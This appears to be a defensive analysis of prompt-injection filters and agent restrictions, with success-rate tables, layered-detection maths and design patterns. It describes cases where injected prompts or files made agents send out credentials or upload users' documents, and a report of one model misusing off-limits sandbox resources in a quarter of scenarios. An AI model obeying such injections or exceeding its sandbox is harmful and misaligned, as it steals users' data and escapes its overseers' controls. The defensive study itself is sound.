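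Something similar could happen with legal contracts. A team could have paired Horizon-Labs with Wolf Defender because of their results on the agent benchmarks. But in one of Heimann and colleagues' contract collections, one filter caught 31.5% of the injections and the other at most 3%, so together they can't have caught more than 34.5%, even with no overlap.

Direct measurements of the overlap between detectors are hard to find. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) comes fairly close by adding three layers of defence one at a time. The first layer filters retrieved text by comparing it with known attacks. The second adds guardrails to the prompt, which mark retrieved text as data and warn the model about injections. The third checks the model's answer. Across 847 attacks on seven language models, the attack success rate fell from 73.2% with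 no defence to 41.0% with the first layer, 23.4% with the first two and 8.7% with all three.

The filter cut the success of basic attacks by 78% but of advanced attacks by only 42%, so the later layers faced a harder mix of attacks. Most of the attacks that survived all three layers were advanced. The first two layers may also overlap. Ramakrishnan and Balaji report that the guardrails reduced two kinds of attack by 62–67%, but adding them after the filter reduced those attacks by only 43–50%. This is weak evidence, because they do not make clear whether the higher figures describe the guardrails alone. The models are also several years old, and the attacks were static.

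An operator can measure overlap more directly by running both filters on the same injected inputs and counting those that neither flags.

### More filters, more false alarms

Two filters catch the most injections if the application acts when either one flags an input, but it then also acts on every false alarm from either filter. The table assumes that each filter misses 10% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. The correlation applies to both misses and false alarms.

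| Rule | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter alone | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Act if either flags | 1% | 5.5% | 1.99% | 1.5% |
| Act only if both flag | 19% | 14.5% | 0.01% | 0.5% |

For the company whose agents read 137,000 inputs a day, a second independent filter would raise false alarms from about 1,370 a day to 2,730. A fair comparison would therefore allow a single filter as many false alarms as the pair. With its threshold lowered to that level, the single filter might catch as many extra injections as a second filter would.

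### A cheap filter followed by a costlier check

In the two-stage design, a fast filter screens every input and sends only what it flags to a slower, more accurate check. This is the last rule in the table, because the application acts only if both stages flag the input. The design is meant to save computing and remove false alarms. According to Kale and Vishwanath, developers who put probes in front of larger classifiers for other risks have cut costs by more than a factor of ten.

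The detection rate of the whole system is

d₁ × d₂,

where d₁ is the first stage's detection rate and d₂ is the share of the injections it flags that the second stage also flags. The second stage never receives the other injections, so improving it can't raise the system's detection rate above d₁. If the first stage catches 82% of successful attacks, as Kale and Vishwanath's improved probe did in new applications, even a perfect second check leaves 18% undetected. If the check misses 10% of what it receives, the total rises to 26%.

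The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, and the second can then remove most of the false alarms. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra alone wrongly flagged 14.3% of clean web pages. Suppose a check with Astra's error rates ran only on pages flagged by a first stage that catches 95% of injections and flags 5% of harmless pages. The combined system would detect about 92% of injections and wrongly flag about 0.7% of harmless pages. This assumes the two stages' errors are independent. Both stages could flag a harmless page that looks like an injection, so the real false-positive rate would probably be higher.

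In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's results, a later stage also corrected some of an earlier one's errors. The false-positive rate fell from 8.2% with the filter alone to 5.7% with all three layers, a drop they attribute largely to the check on the model's answer.

### A filter and a model that resists injections

Training the agent's model to ignore injections adds a layer of defence that needs no separate detector. Kale and Vishwanath found that agents often ignore the attacks that a probe misses, so a trained model and a filter can together stop more attacks than they would if they failed independently.

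Chen and colleagues found that models often follow injections they can recognise. This suggests that even a filter built on the agent's own model could catch many of the attacks that the agent would obey.

Anthropic's figures from November 2025 for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, show how much protection safeguards added to four models. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, from the test described earlier, with 100 attempts per environment.

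| Model | Model alone | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8 | 10.7 | 2.0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0 | 11.1 | 2.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The original safeguards added little protection. For Opus 4.5, the drop from 8.0% to 7.6% could be chance, since each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. The improved safeguards made a large difference for every model, so knowing that a system has a filter is almost no help in judging how much protection the filter adds.

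Better detection may explain only part of the second step. Anthropic improved its classifiers, but it also changed how the system steers the model after they flag content. Since a flag in this product doesn't necessarily block the content, the original classifiers may have flagged many attacks that the rest of the system failed to stop.

The protection from the improved safeguards and the model's own resistance nearly multiplied. Attacks succeeded 58% as often against Opus 4.5 alone as against Sonnet 4.5 alone. If the safeguards had stopped the same share of attacks against both models, the success rate against Opus 4.5 with safeguards would have been 1.1% instead of 1.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Anthropic says even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would have a 51% chance of at least one success.

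Models have since become more resistant. Without safeguards, the attack success rate in Anthropic's later browser test fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 compares coding results with and without probes. As in the earlier coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no probes | Attempts that succeeded, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
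|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 | 18 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 31 | 20 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 | 11 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 | 5 |

The probes stopped between 70% and 85% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, a share similar to that of the improved browser safeguards. But the choice of model mattered more, since Sonnet 5 without probes had a lower attack success rate than Opus 5 with them. Anthropic reports that the newer Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card.

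The results for Opus 5 also show that layers can weaken together. In its own system card, published in July, 0.56% of attempts succeeded without probes and 0.18% with them. Both figures had risen by September, probably because Gray Swan had trained a stronger attacker. A skilled attacker looks for injections that both pass the filter and get the agent to follow them, so neither layer's result against a weaker attacker reliably predicts how well it will hold up against a stronger one.

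Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic says that an attack would have to defeat the probes and this classifier "independently". An attack does have to get past both, but the two failures may not be statistically independent, because an injection that reads like routine work may also ask for an action that looks routine. Anthropic estimates that the classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked. If it missed the same share of injected actions, independently of the probes, Fable 5.1's rate of 2.05% would fall to 0.35%. If the attacks that pass the probes all led to routine-looking actions, the rate would stay close to 2.05%.

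Buyers of other products usually can't make these calculations. In a comparison, VentureBeat found that OpenAI had published a single prompt injection score for GPT-5.5, based on known attacks, and that Google had published none for Gemini 3.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Permissions and network rules can protect a system even when an injection goes undetected. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft. Willison notes that when researchers reported such attacks on commercial products, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the way data was sent out.

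The "Agents Rule of Two", described in an SC Media article by a writer at the security company Sophos, extends this idea to other kinds of damage. Under this rule, an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' email and a company's files could draft a reply, but a person would have to send it.

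In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and sent them to an outside server. The instructions came from the user, so a filter on tool outputs would not have inspected them, and they looked like an ordinary task. Limits such as blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have prevented the theft.

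Limits can also work as designed but permit more than their designers realised. Claude Cowork's network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. Anthropic fixed this by allowing only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

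The model shouldn't be responsible for enforcing its own limits, and Anthropic's documentation says that a model's behaviour is not a security control. Anthropic tested six Claude models in deliberately weakened sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict a program's access to files and networks. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused off-limits resources in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6–1.6% for the newest models.

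### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

Some designs let an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose its actions. Willison reviews six such patterns from a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent decides on all its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry could change the text of the email but not who receives it.

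In Willison's dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which can't call tools. The privileged model gets only a label for each result, such as "summary 1", which it can use to have the software show the summary to the user. In CaMeL, Google DeepMind's extension of this design, the privileged model writes a small program that specifies the tool calls. The software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and applies fixed rules to allow or block each action.

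These designs make agents less useful, because an agent that has to plan in advance can't change course after reading something unexpected. For example, a user couldn't ask the agent to do whatever their manager's latest email requests, because the design prevents it from following instructions in emails. SC Media reported that no mainstream agent tool had adopted CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern, and that companies had abandoned pilot projects because tight restrictions made the agents ineffective. Willison adds that the patterns don't help people who set up their own combinations of tools from different suppliers.

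Restrictions mainly reduce the damage from a missed injection, while filters reduce the chance of one. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 agents expected 50 compromises a year. If each causes $10,000 in damage, the expected annual loss is $500,000. A filter with half the miss rate would reduce that to $250,000, and restrictions that prevent 90% of the damage would reduce it to $50,000. Using both would reduce it to $25,000.

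The restrictions would also keep more of their value against an attacker who adapts. If attackers found wording that raised the filter's miss rate from 20% to 99%, the number of compromises would rise to almost 250, but the restrictions would still prevent 90% of the damage from each, unless the attackers also found a gap in the restrictions.

### Is an imperfect filter worth having?

Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". He named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats an attacker's data as commands. Web developers can prevent SQL injection by sending data and commands separately, so they have no reason to accept a filter that misses one attack in twenty, but language models have no equivalent separation.

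The case for filters also rests on the lack of a complete solution. Agents are already reading strangers' text, and many need capabilities that a strict design would remove. Anthropic argues that defences should overlap, and that the model and its classifiers have to provide more of the protection where restrictions on the environment aren't available. Filters may also catch attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as an injection that distorts a summary the user asked for. A network rule can't prevent those attacks, although many filters are poor at catching them too.

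The table shows the chance of at least one compromise, calculated with the cumulative formula for a filter that catches 95% of injections and an agent that obeys 5% of the injections it reads. In ordinary traffic, 1 input in 10,000 contains an injection.

| Situation | No filter | 95% filter |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, 50,000 ordinary inputs | 22% | 1.2% |
| One agent, 50 targeted emails | 92% | 12% |
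| One agent, 500 targeted emails | over 99.9% | 71% |
| One agent, 50 emails in wording the filter misses 99% of the time | 92% | 92% |
| 1,000 agents, 50 million ordinary inputs | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The first two rows support using a filter, and the next two support Willison. The last row fits both positions. The company will almost certainly have a compromise with or without the filter, so the filter can't guarantee safety. But it reduces the expected number of compromises from 250 a year to 12.5, which would be well worth paying for if each compromise does limited damage and the false alarms are manageable.

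If a single compromise could ruin the company, 12.5 a year is no more acceptable than 250. The company would have to remove the capability that allows such damage rather than rely on a better filter.

A filter can also increase the total risk if an operator relies on it to give an agent more access. The 95% filter cuts the number of successful background injections by a factor of 20. If the operator then connects the agent to systems where a compromise is 20 times as harmful, the expected loss from these injections is the same as it was without the filter, and an attacker who gets past the filter can do far more damage.
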